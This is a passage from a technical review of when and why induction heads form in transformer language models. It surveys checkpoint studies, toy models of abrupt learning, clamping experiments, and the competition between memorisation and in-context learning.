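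The Pythia suite has been the main source of evidence on when induction heads form, since this can't be determined from finished models. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction scores in seven Pythia models rose sharply at about step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), then levelled off or declined slightly. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, also observed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the Pythia models they examined. Both results agree well with the 2022 window, as far as can be judged from the sparse early checkpoints.

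The evidence from other model families is rougher. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. At least three heads passed a strict test for induction by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, all within roughly the first 2% of training. The OLMoE figure is its earliest public checkpoint. The previous Pythia checkpoint in the study was at about 1 billion tokens, so the heads could have formed at any time between 1 and 6 billion. OLMo does look later than the others, since it has public checkpoints at 2 and 10 billion tokens, though the strict threshold may explain part of the delay.

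Other composed heads form in a window that overlaps with the formation of induction heads, which confounds the token-loss difference. Tigges and colleagues tracked several of these other kinds of head in Pythia. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday, appeared at around the same time as induction heads. Name-mover heads, which help a model to finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens and rely on information from earlier heads. The size of the confound is unknown because Tigges and colleagues did not measure how much these heads contribute to the token-loss difference.

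Some attention patterns form after the phase change. Many heads in trained models put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. Xu found that the share of such heads in OLMo 1B jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion training tokens, long after the induction heads had formed.

The heads that first perform induction are often not the ones that perform it at the end of training. Xu found that, of all the heads that passed the test either when the circuit formed or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads almost completely lost the behaviour. In OLMo, by contrast, new heads joined and none dropped out. Tigges and colleagues saw heads exchange roles in Pythia too, while the model's method for solving the John-and-Mary task stayed much the same. The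 function therefore persists after the phase change, but the heads that perform it can change, so an ablation at the end of training may test different heads from those that produced the original jump.

Aoyama and colleagues did the repeated runs that the 2022 study lacked, training GPT-2-style models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters from scratch. Prefix-matching scores again rose abruptly. In each of six training configurations, the timing was nearly the same across three seeds. Model size did not help predict the timing, even when they included Pythia models of up to seven billion parameters, but the amount of text processed in each update did affect it. With larger batches, the change came after fewer updates but more tokens. The figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore applies to a particular training set-up, and other reports put the change as early as 64 million tokens.

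The abruptness varies as well. When Aoyama and colleagues shortened the training texts, the prefix-matching score rose more gently, and with texts of 16 tokens or fewer it did not rise at all. Short natural texts contain fewer repeated pairs of words, and this is probably the obstacle rather than length itself, since Lieberum had found that models easily learn induction from artificial sequences of only four tokens.

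## Why the circuit forms suddenly

An induction head improves predictions only when three steps work together. The model must record the previous token, match on that record and copy the result. If one step is missing, improving the others hardly changes the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss, so all three steps develop slowly at first. As each step improves, improving the others lowers the loss more, so they all develop faster.

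Most explanations of the phase change start from this idea but differ on which part is slowest and what determines how long the wait lasts.

### A toy calculation

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. It is only an illustration, and nothing in it models a transformer. Let $k$ numbers stand for the parts of a circuit, and suppose the circuit works only as well as their product:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k)^2$$

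Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes each factor at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (1 - x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k)\prod_{j \neq i} x_j$$

so the speed of each factor depends on the product of the others. If every factor starts at 0.01, they all stay equal, and their common value $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1 - x^k)\,x^{k-1}$$

The starting speed is 0.99 with one factor, about 0.01 with two and about 0.0001 with three. We count the circuit as half complete when the product reaches one half.

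With one factor, $dx/dt = 1 - x$, which gives $t = \ln(0.99/0.5) \approx 0.7$.

With two, the product $p = x^2$ follows $dp/dt = 2p(1-p)$ and starts at 0.0001, so $t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.9999/0.0001) \approx 4.6$.

With three, $x$ has to climb from 0.01 to 0.794, the cube root of one half:

$$t = \int_{0.01}^{0.794} \frac{dx}{x^2(1-x^3)} = \int_{0.01}^{0.794} \left(\frac{1}{x^2} + \frac{x}{1-x^3}\right) dx \approx 98.7 + 0.4 \approx 99$$

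Nearly all of that time comes from the $1/x^2$ term, when $x$ is still tiny.

| Factors | Time until product is 0.1 | Time until product is 0.5 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 99 | 2.0 |

The wait before the rise gets longer from case to case, but the rise itself always takes about two units of time. The three-factor circuit seems to form suddenly because its rise is short compared with the wait.

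The wait also depends on the starting values. Halving them to 0.005 lengthens it to about 5.3 with two factors and 199 with three. If two or more factors start at exactly zero, no factor ever changes, because they start at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero even though nearby points have lower loss. With the original starting values, fixing one of three factors at 1 leaves a two-factor problem and cuts the wait from 99 to 4.6, and fixing two cuts it to 0.7.

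A model with only one trainable part should show no such wait. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves one such case exactly. It studies a one-layer network that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Bai and Huang merge the query and key matrices into one and fix the value matrix, so only the merged matrix is trained. The prediction is then linear in the trainable weights. Each independent direction in weight space approaches its final value exponentially, and the training loss falls fastest at the start. Learning to use context therefore does not by itself produce a plateau, at least in a task this simple.

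### Holding parts of the circuit in place

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) applies the toy calculation's method of fixing factors to a real network. The researchers trained two-layer, attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer on short sequences such as A 0 B 1 A, where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits for labels. The model has to give the label that followed the earlier A. The researchers drew new labels for every sequence, so memorising which label belongs to which character would not help.

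With five possible labels, random guessing is right 20% of the time. The model soon reached 50% accuracy and stayed there, giving about equal weight to the two labels in the sequence. Then it jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The model also succeeded on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training, so it had learned a general rule.

To find out which parts caused the delay, Singh and colleagues replaced some of the network's activations with ideal ones at every training step and let the rest learn, a method they call clamping. Ordinary activation patching tests a finished model or a checkpoint, whereas clamping also changes what the model learns. For these experiments they kept only one head in the second layer, since one was enough to produce the jump.

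The researchers first forced a head in the first layer to attend only to the previous token, and the loss still showed a similar phase change. They then supplied everything the first layer contributes to matching, which is a record at each position of the token before it. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, a perfect previous-token head would record A at the second position, 0 at the third and B at the fourth. They used these ideal records to calculate where the second layer attended, but took the layer's values from the original sequence.

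To clamp the match, the researchers fixed the second-layer head's attention on the correct label, so the network only had to learn to copy it. To clamp copying instead, they used the head's raw attention scores for the two labels as the model's output scores, so attending to the correct label was the same as giving the correct answer.

| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
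|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then phase change |
| Attention to the previous token | Most of the circuit | Similar phase change |
| First layer's contribution | Matching and copying | Phase change, under 40% as long |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Brief plateau, then a phase change about a quarter as long |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
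| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: the previous-token operation in the first layer, query-key matching, and label copying. Copying was the unexpected one because earlier researchers had focused on how the head finds the right token and assumed that copying it was easy.

Of the three operations, the evidence is better for matching and copying, which each developed smoothly when trained alone. The researchers never trained the first-layer operation alone, but inferred its role from what happened when they supplied it. With copying clamped, for instance, a phase change remained unless they also clamped the first layer.

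Clamping activations was necessary because supplying finished weights gave confusing results. The second layer learned much more slowly with a trained first layer from another seed than with one from its own seed. Both first layers recorded the previous token well, but in different directions of the residual stream. A previous-token head is therefore of limited use until the induction head learns to read from the directions that the previous-token head writes to.

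Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, inserted a perfect version of the match into each, and measured how well the model copied. By this measure, copying also seemed to go through a phase change, but it developed smoothly when they trained the model with the match clamped. In an ordinary run, copying gets little useful input until matching improves, so it improves suddenly when matching does. A sudden improvement in one component is therefore poor evidence that the component itself is hard to learn.

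### Spare heads

The full network formed several induction heads. Disabling any one of them except the strongest made almost no difference, and disabling the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 98%. Keeping only the strongest induction head also gave about 98%. The weaker heads could together nearly replace the strongest, so removing heads one at a time can badly understate how much induction contributes. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and these were also partly interchangeable, since each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

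The finished model can do without most of the heads it builds, but the extra heads seem to speed up learning. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one second-layer head to operate during training, the model still learned the task, whichever head they chose, but the jump came later.

The induction heads' contributions are roughly additive, but the jump can't depend on adding them up, because networks with a single second-layer head also show it. The interaction between the parts of one circuit explains this result better. Barez and colleagues instead cite this study for the view that many heads develop induction gradually and together produce the sharp change.

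The division into subcircuits also explained some differences in timing. Training on more kinds of character delayed the phase change by slowing the learning of matching, but not copying. More possible labels slowed copying instead. Singh and colleagues did not test language models, but they suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads there for the same reason.

### Reducing the circuit to a few numbers

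The same jump appears in networks simple enough to describe with two or three parameters. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a two-layer network with one attention head per layer on sequences of eight item–label pairs, with 32 possible labels. Accuracy rose slowly from about 1 in 32 towards 1 in 8 as the network learned to guess a label that occurred in the sequence, then jumped to 100%. In all six seeds, attention to the previous token and to the correct label both appeared at the jump.

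Reddy then replaced the two attention layers with a minimal model. One parameter, called $b$ here, sets how strongly each token attends to the one before it. Before training, attention at position $i$ is spread evenly over $i$ tokens. With the parameter, the previous token's share is

$$q = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + i - 1}$$

At position 16, the share is 6% when $b$ is 0, 33% when $b$ is 2 and 91% when $b$ is 5. A second parameter, $m$, sets how strongly the query matches what the first layer recorded. The score for the correct label is roughly $mq$. This score passes through its own softmax, and the result goes to a classifier that ends in another softmax.

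When either $q$ or $m$ is small, changing the other has little effect. This is the product from the toy calculation, with a nonlinear function applied to each factor. Reddy describes the arrangement as three nested logits that the network learns in sequence, and attributes the jump to cliffs that the nesting creates in the loss.

The minimal model also helped test whether the guessing stage is necessary for the induction head to form. Reddy originally included a third parameter that let the query attend to labels in general. Fixing it at zero did not prevent the abrupt transition. The full network learns to attend to labels in general first, but the induction head can form without this step.

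Reddy chose this model's parameters by hand. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a similar set from gradient descent. Their simplified transformer has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the dimension of an item, a label or a position vector. With $D = 64$, it has about 115,000. They proved that, under their assumptions, training uses only 19 directions in the space of weights, whatever the size of the model.

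The proof relies on symmetry. If the training data look statistically the same after any rotation of the item vectors, the average gradient cannot favour one direction over another. Because training starts with all weights at zero, each block of every weight matrix then stays a multiple of either the identity matrix or a fixed matrix that links each item's position to its label's. There are 19 such multiples, which the researchers call pseudo-parameters.

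Three of the 19 grew large, and together they form the induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query match that item, and the third outputs the label found. Training only these three produced almost the same loss curve, with the drop coming slightly sooner, so the other 16 are not needed to get the circuit started.

They then worked out how long each part takes to form, counting a part as formed when its pseudo-parameter reaches one half. With $N$ item–label pairs in the context, the times grow as follows:

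$$T_{\text{output}} = \Theta(N), \qquad T_{\text{match}} = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_{\text{previous}} = \Theta(N^2)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the time grows in proportion to the expression in brackets once $N$ is large. Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the total time.

All three parts start at zero, and in the toy calculation they would stay there. Training can begin because an untrained attention head returns the average of everything it can see. That average includes the correct label, diluted by a factor of about $N$, and the output part learns to use it first. The match then starts to improve because each label's average includes its own item, also diluted by about $N$, so the combined dilution is about $N^2$. The previous-token part always forms last, and it forms quickly because it has a strong gradient once the output and matching parts are in place.

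This order fits the 50% plateau that Singh and colleagues saw. A network that can output labels but can't yet choose between them would give both labels in the sequence equal probability. But in the toy calculation, all the factors grow together, and only the size of the starting weights determines the wait. Muşat and colleagues attribute the wait to the length of the context.

### Slow attention and the benefit of repetition

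Other experiments test whether attention is especially slow to learn. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer model on a task that needs no induction. Given 16 numbers, the model must repeat the first and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 from any total of 17 or more. The model soon learned to repeat the first number, but its loss then plateaued until it abruptly learned the sums.

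The model's attention changed more gradually than its loss. The share of attention on the positions needed for each answer increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell. Multiplying attention to those positions by 10 from the beginning made the model learn sooner, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau.

Gopalani and Hu removed the plateau by supplying the final attention pattern and training the other layers from scratch, but supplying the final MLP or embeddings did not remove it. This doesn't fit a simple product of factors, in which supplying any one shortens the wait by the same amount. Attention was the bottleneck in this task, and they leave open why it is slow to learn.

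During the plateau, the model also repeated itself, and the vectors at different positions became nearly parallel. Several Pythia models went through a similar collapse within a few steps of the start of training. In OLMo-2 7B, the average cosine similarity between these vectors (1 means exactly parallel) fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Real models therefore pass through a comparable early state, but the measurements do not establish that slow attention causes it or that leaving it is related to induction heads.

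*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason for the slowness. A sparse attention pattern puts most of its weight on a few tokens. If only one token in a text of length $T$ matters, it initially contributes just $1/T$ of what the head reads, because attention starts out uniform, and the rest is noise.

In their simplest model, $w$ measures how well the network has learned to use the relevant token and $a$ is that token's lead in attention score over the others. Both start at zero. If each token is a vector of dimension $d$, then early in training

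$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1 + a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

At first only $w$ can grow, because attending to the right token doesn't help until the network can use it. As $w$ grows, $a$ starts to grow too, and each then speeds up the other's growth. The time spent on the plateau is proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,T$, up to a logarithmic factor, and simulations of the model closely matched this scaling.

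The theory also predicts that repetition helps. If the relevant token appears $B$ times in the text, it receives $B$ times as much attention from the start, and the plateau is about $B$ times shorter. Using the same relevant token in many different training texts also helps, but less directly. The network quickly learns to use this familiar token and, in doing so, learns where to attend, which makes unfamiliar tokens easier to learn.

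Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on a recall task that an induction head can solve. The time needed to reach 5% accuracy followed

$$T_{\text{plateau}} \approx 0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the vocabulary lengthened the wait by a factor of about 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs by about 4.8. The second figure is not far from the factor of four that Muşat and colleagues derived for a much simpler network. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is so high because the circuit has two sparse patterns to learn, one in each layer. The two patterns formed at the same time, in a single jump.

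Repetition within a text made the circuit form up to four times sooner, and repetition across texts up to twice as soon. Too much repetition led the model to strategies that failed on texts without it. For example, if the query item occurs several times, picking the most frequent value often works, which reduces the need for an induction head.

### A jump in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, treat the comparison with physics formally. They study a single attention layer that must output the previous token at each position, which is the first half of the induction circuit. They use Bayesian statistics to calculate which attention pattern is most probable after the network has learned from a given number of training sequences, rather than following the network through training.

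Small weights, which give nearly uniform attention, are more probable to begin with, but the training data make attention to the previous token more probable, and this effect strengthens as the amount of data grows. With softmax attention, a single number can describe how far the pattern has moved from uniform attention towards copying. Plotting the negative logarithm of the probability against this number gives a curve whose lowest point is the most probable pattern.

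For a range of dataset sizes, this landscape has two valleys, one near uniform attention and one at copying. With few sequences, the first valley is deeper. At about 300 sequences in the main example, the second becomes deeper, and the most probable pattern jumps from one to the other without passing through intermediate patterns. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and boiling water is a familiar example. Networks trained in the usual way showed the same jump at nearly the same point. The number of sequences required for the jump grows with their length $L$ roughly as $L \ln^2 L$.

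With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the network instead learned first to attend to all tokens equally, then shifted gradually towards the previous token as the researchers gave it more data. Lavie and colleagues conclude that no observable quantity could predict the jump that occurs with softmax attention.

That conclusion applies to a series of networks, each trained to the end on a different amount of data. Checkpoints from a single run might still give warning, and Gopalani and Hu did see attention change before the loss fell. They used linear attention in their main experiments but reported similar results with softmax. The two findings are compatible because a network partway through training differs from one that has finished training on less data. In language-model training, most text is new, so training time and the amount of data increase together, and it isn't clear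 which theory describes a checkpoint better.

Lavie and colleagues also fairly criticize theories that calculate formation times, because a formula for when a head forms cannot show whether the change is truly discontinuous or continuous but fast. In the toy calculation, for example, the product rises smoothly, however abrupt the curve looks when zoomed out.

### From small tasks to language models

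In the theories of training time, parts of the circuit reinforce one another and a partial solution often comes first, but the theories differ on the order in which the parts form. In the analysis by Muşat and colleagues, attention to the previous token forms last. Zucchet and colleagues saw both attention patterns form together, as did Reddy. The measurements also differ, since a pseudo-parameter reaching one half is a different event from attention becoming visibly concentrated.

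Several assumptions behind these results fail for real language models. The most important may be that the circuit's parts have no use outside it. In most of the induction experiments, only the final answer counts towards the loss. A language model has to predict every token, and knowing the token before the current one helps it do so, for example when completing a common three-word phrase. Copying is also useful by itself, as the copying heads in one-layer models show. A language model may therefore have rough versions of these two parts before the induction circuit forms.

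This makes the real phase change harder to explain. In the toy calculation, once two of the circuit's three factors are in place, the third forms smoothly and with little delay. In a real model, the existing heads may write to directions that later heads don't yet read from, as in the experiments with first layers from other seeds. The softmax alone might also make the remaining part form abruptly. None of these studies tests either explanation in a language model.

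Context length is another difficulty. If the quadratic law held everywhere, going from 8 pairs to 4,096 would multiply the formation time by about 260,000. But in the pretraining runs of Aoyama and colleagues, the circuit formed earlier with longer texts, probably because they contain more repetitions, whereas extra pairs in the artificial tasks are only distractions. Names and phrases in natural text also tend to recur close together, which Muşat and colleagues suggest shortens the effective context. This agrees with the benefit of repetition that Zucchet and colleagues measured.

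The mathematical models also assume plain gradient descent, usually starting from weights of zero. Language models start from random weights and normally train with Adam, a method that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small step, although noise can still obscure the gradient. Zucchet and colleagues found that replacing Adam with plain gradient descent delayed the jump substantially and made it more sensitive to the difficulty of the task. The exponents in their formula also changed with the optimiser and the architecture, so they can't be assumed to hold for another model.

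Real models also have many heads and layers. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes heads that first compete to learn the same dominant pattern and then specialise one after another. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) follows 12 seeds of a three-layer model in which three different induction circuits compete. Theorists often describe such training as a series of plateaus near saddle points, each ending when the network learns something new. Barez and colleagues caution that the link between this account and how attention heads specialise is not fully established for realistic transformers.

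The closest thing to clamping in a language model is still the smeared-keys experiment by Olsson and colleagues. Their two-layer model improved earlier, as expected if the first layer's work is part of the delay, but the experiment did not separate matching from copying. Singh and colleagues think clamping could be feasible in large models because, although each step takes about three times as much compute as a measurement at a checkpoint, an isolated part may need far fewer steps to form.

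## Competition between memorising and learning from context

During a plateau in the loss, the network may be using a simpler strategy, and the loss drops when a better one replaces it. A plateau is therefore not necessarily the period before a single circuit starts working. The training data determines which strategies can lower the loss, and some of them rely more on memory than on context.

### From counting tokens to counting pairs

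*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman et al., 2024) trained small transformers on a task in which every stage of learning corresponds to a known strategy. Each training sequence came from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own random transition probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

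Suppose there are three possible tokens and the sequence so far is A B C C C A B C C A. An untrained network gives each token the same probability. A network that counts single tokens favours C, which makes up half of the sequence. The best strategy is to look only at what followed the earlier As, which was B both times. If token $j$ has followed token $i$ a total of $c_{ij}$ times, out of $N_i$ transitions from $i$, and there are $k$ possible tokens, the best estimate of the probability of $j$ is

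$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

The 1 and the $k$ keep the estimate cautious when there are few observations. For B in this sequence, it is $(2+1)/(2+3)$, or 60%.

| Stage | A | B | C | Loss if B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| Single-token counts | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.61 |
| Pair counts | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.51 |

Counting single tokens would do worse than guessing if B came next here, but it does better on average over many chains.

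The trained two-layer networks counted pairs with an induction circuit. Its second layer attended to every position that followed an earlier A, and averaging over those positions gives the proportions used in the formula. One-layer networks never made the final jump.

The two-layer networks' loss fell quickly to about the level of single-token counting, stayed near it for a long time, then dropped close to the best possible value. During this plateau, the networks' predictions also closely matched single-token counts.

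Edelman and colleagues tested whether this intermediate strategy helps or hinders learning by training networks on chains in which token frequencies carried no useful information. These networks learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The easier solution therefore seems to delay the better one, although the altered chains might also be easier to learn from in other ways. A possible reason for the delay comes from a simplified model, in which the first gradient step pushes the first layer mainly towards attending to the current token, which suits single-token counting. Attention to the previous token becomes dominant only at the second step.

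Pair counting may have little to do with how a network gets off the plateau. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that random chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to the token they were at two steps earlier. Copying the previous token therefore helps a little, so attention to that token starts to grow. As their theory predicted, when they removed this correlation from the data, the attention parameter grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

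Networks go through more stages when the task is more complex. When Edelman and colleagues made each token depend on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages. It first guessed uniformly, then based its predictions on the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, and finally triples.

### Data that favour learning from context

Their networks had no chains to memorise because the study assumed unlimited data, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes. When the same facts recur throughout training, a network can store them in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning. For example, if a handwritten character always has the label 24, the network can either memorise the label or find the character earlier in the context and copy the label beside it. In such experiments, "in-context learning" usually means this copying,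 which is a narrow, extractive ability.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, examined which data favour memorising and which favour learning from context. They trained 12-layer transformers on eight image–label pairs followed by a query image. Labels normally stayed fixed during training, so memorising them could always work. In "bursty" sequences, the query's class also appeared three times among the eight pairs, so copying the label from the context worked too. They tested copying on new characters with randomly assigned labels, and memorising on familiar characters that had no match in the context.

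In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of classes. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, strengthened in-context learning and weakened memorising. Giving a class several possible labels also helped in-context learning, provided the label stayed the same within a sequence. More variation between images of the same class helped too, because although it made the task harder, it hurt memorising more than copying. Ordinary text has similar properties. For example, a character's surname may be rare in the training data as a whole but appear hundreds of times in one novel.

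When all classes were equally common, no network was good at both strategies. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the $r$-th most common class proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for many natural languages, a single network memorised the common classes and used the context to classify new ones. The architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks with as many parameters did not learn from context on the same data.

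### A race between two circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, argue that their network learned from context when it could do so faster than it could memorise, not because it lacked the capacity to memorise everything. Their one-layer transformer saw 100 item–label pairs, then a copy of one of the items, whose label it had to predict. Each token combined an item with its label, so the network did not need a previous-token head. It memorised the pairs when the whole dataset had far fewer than about 10,000 of them, and learned to copy labels from context when the dataset had far more.

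In their simplified version, an attention head copies labels, an MLP memorises them, and the network adds the two outputs. Let $m$ be the strength of the head's matching and $w$ the strength of its copying. With $N$ pairs in the context, they change early in training at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{m} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{m}$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1. At first $c_1$ is about one half, and it falls as the MLP memorises. Because $c_1$ multiplies both rates, memorising slows the growth of the copying circuit, even though the MLP and the circuit share no weights. If the MLP finishes memorising first, the copying circuit never forms.

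Without any memorising, and with $w$ starting at zero, the time to learn copying depends exponentially on the starting value $m_0$:

$$t \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\,N e^{-m_0}$$

This holds when $m_0$ is close to zero. When it is well below zero, the time is roughly $Ne^{-2m_0}$, so lowering $m_0$ by 1 makes it about seven times as long. Small differences between seeds can therefore cause large differences in timing, with a few runs taking much longer than the rest. Near the threshold of 10,000 pairs, such differences also determine whether copying or memorising develops first. In about 250 runs near this threshold, most networks either learned copying fairly early or did not learn it.

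The best evidence for the race is that it predicts how the threshold grows with $N$. In separate experiments, MLPs memorised every dataset tested, in a time that grew as the number of pairs to the power 0.7. Since the time to learn copying is proportional to $N$, the threshold should grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent was 1.41.

In language models, by contrast, the timing of induction heads has varied little between random seeds, possibly because these models have many heads and only some of them need favourable initial weights.

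### The circuits on each side

Gibson and colleagues traced the competing circuits in a two-layer transformer with MLPs by ablating one connection at a time. They again used Markov chains, but drew every training sequence from a fixed set of $K$ chains, so the network could memorise the chains' transition probabilities.

The generalising circuit is an induction circuit that counts pairs, as in the networks of Edelman and colleagues. The memorising circuit works quite differently:

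1. The first layer's attention and MLP encode each pair of neighbouring tokens.
2. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence. The resulting vector identifies the chain.
3. The last MLP combines this vector with the current token and retrieves the memorised probabilities.

When the researchers took the vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain. The memorising circuit therefore also learns from context, in the broad sense of using the input to improve its predictions. It uses the context to recognise a familiar chain, whereas the induction circuit estimates the probabilities anew from each sequence, so it also works on unfamiliar chains.

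With fewer than about 94 chains, the network went from single-token counting to memorising and never formed an induction head. Just above that number, it formed one first and memorised later. The researchers estimate that beyond about 7,000 chains it would never switch to memorising, because the last MLP could not retrieve so many sets of probabilities. Speed therefore matters at the lower threshold and capacity at the upper one. The lower threshold is better established, since the upper one comes from extrapolating the time until memorising takes over.

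Two interventions support the view that a race between memorising and learning from context sets the lower threshold. Slowing only the learning of attention to the previous token roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last MLP the identity of the chain that produced the sequence made memorising faster and raised the threshold about tenfold.

### Fit against complexity

A race does not explain why a network that will eventually memorise should first learn a strategy that fits its training data less well. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that networks start with a preference for simple solutions and give it up as evidence accumulates. They treat a network's output as a weighted average of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that each sequence comes from one of the tasks in the training set. The generalising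 predictor allows for any task of the same kind. After $t$ training steps, their weights satisfy

$$\log\frac{\text{weight on memorising}}{\text{weight on generalising}} = \gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data, and $\Delta C$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so it is normally the more complex one.

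Early in training the complexity term dominates, and the network generalises. The other term grows with $t$, and the two balance at

$$t^{*} = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

after which memorising has the larger weight. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling $\Delta C$ would make the switch take four times as long. Adding tasks increases the complexity gap and can also shrink the difference in loss, so the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. It might even become infinite.

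Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three numbers ($\alpha$, $\gamma$ and one that scales the complexity penalty) to checkpoints from 11 training runs at a time. They repeated this for three kinds of task and many network settings. For linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions, and it also worked well for conditions left out of the fitting.

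This is an impressive fit for a formula that doesn't use the network's weights, but it reveals little about mechanism. The formula has no term for the seed, so it can't explain why runs that differ only in their seed split into two groups near a threshold. Gibson and colleagues moved the boundary by slowing one part of a circuit, without changing the loss or complexity of either predictor. The formula could match that result only with different fitted parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues regard their assumed link between compressibility and what is simple for a transformer as a crucial limitation.

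### How the ability can fade

An ability that emerged earlier in training may disappear if memorising overtakes learning from context. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports this in models trained on fully bursty image sequences for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as Chan and colleagues had trained theirs. Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then gradually declined, but the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

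Making the network deeper did not reliably prevent the decline in learning from context. More classes slowed the decline, and a Zipf exponent of 1 postponed it, but with an exponent of 2 the ability never appeared. Penalising large weights seemed to stop the decline, at least for as long as training ran. The penalty helped when applied only to the MLPs or the image-processing layers, but not when applied only to attention, which suggests that it worked by holding back memorising.

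Nguyen and Reddy's model can explain part of this fading. In it, memorising continues slowly after copying has formed, and the attention head becomes less useful. A penalty on the head's weights then shrinks them towards zero. But the model predicts no fading without such a penalty, whereas Singh and colleagues saw fading without one.

Experiments on a smaller network showed that the replacement relied on context as well as memory. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on two image–label pairs followed by a query. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and Y has label 25. If a test swaps the labels and then asks about X, copying from the context gives 25. Late in training, the network answered 24, the label it remembered, but it could do so only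 if that label appeared somewhere in the context.

The second-layer heads that had performed induction took part in this hybrid strategy with little change, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the networks behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. The ability to learn from context therefore faded because the first-layer heads took on another role, even though the second-layer heads remained usable for induction.

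The shared second layer also helped in-context learning to emerge. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. Even a second layer trained only on data for the hybrid strategy helped, if they took it from midway through that training. A rival strategy can thus help a circuit form faster if the two share parts, whereas single-token counting seemed to delay pair counting.

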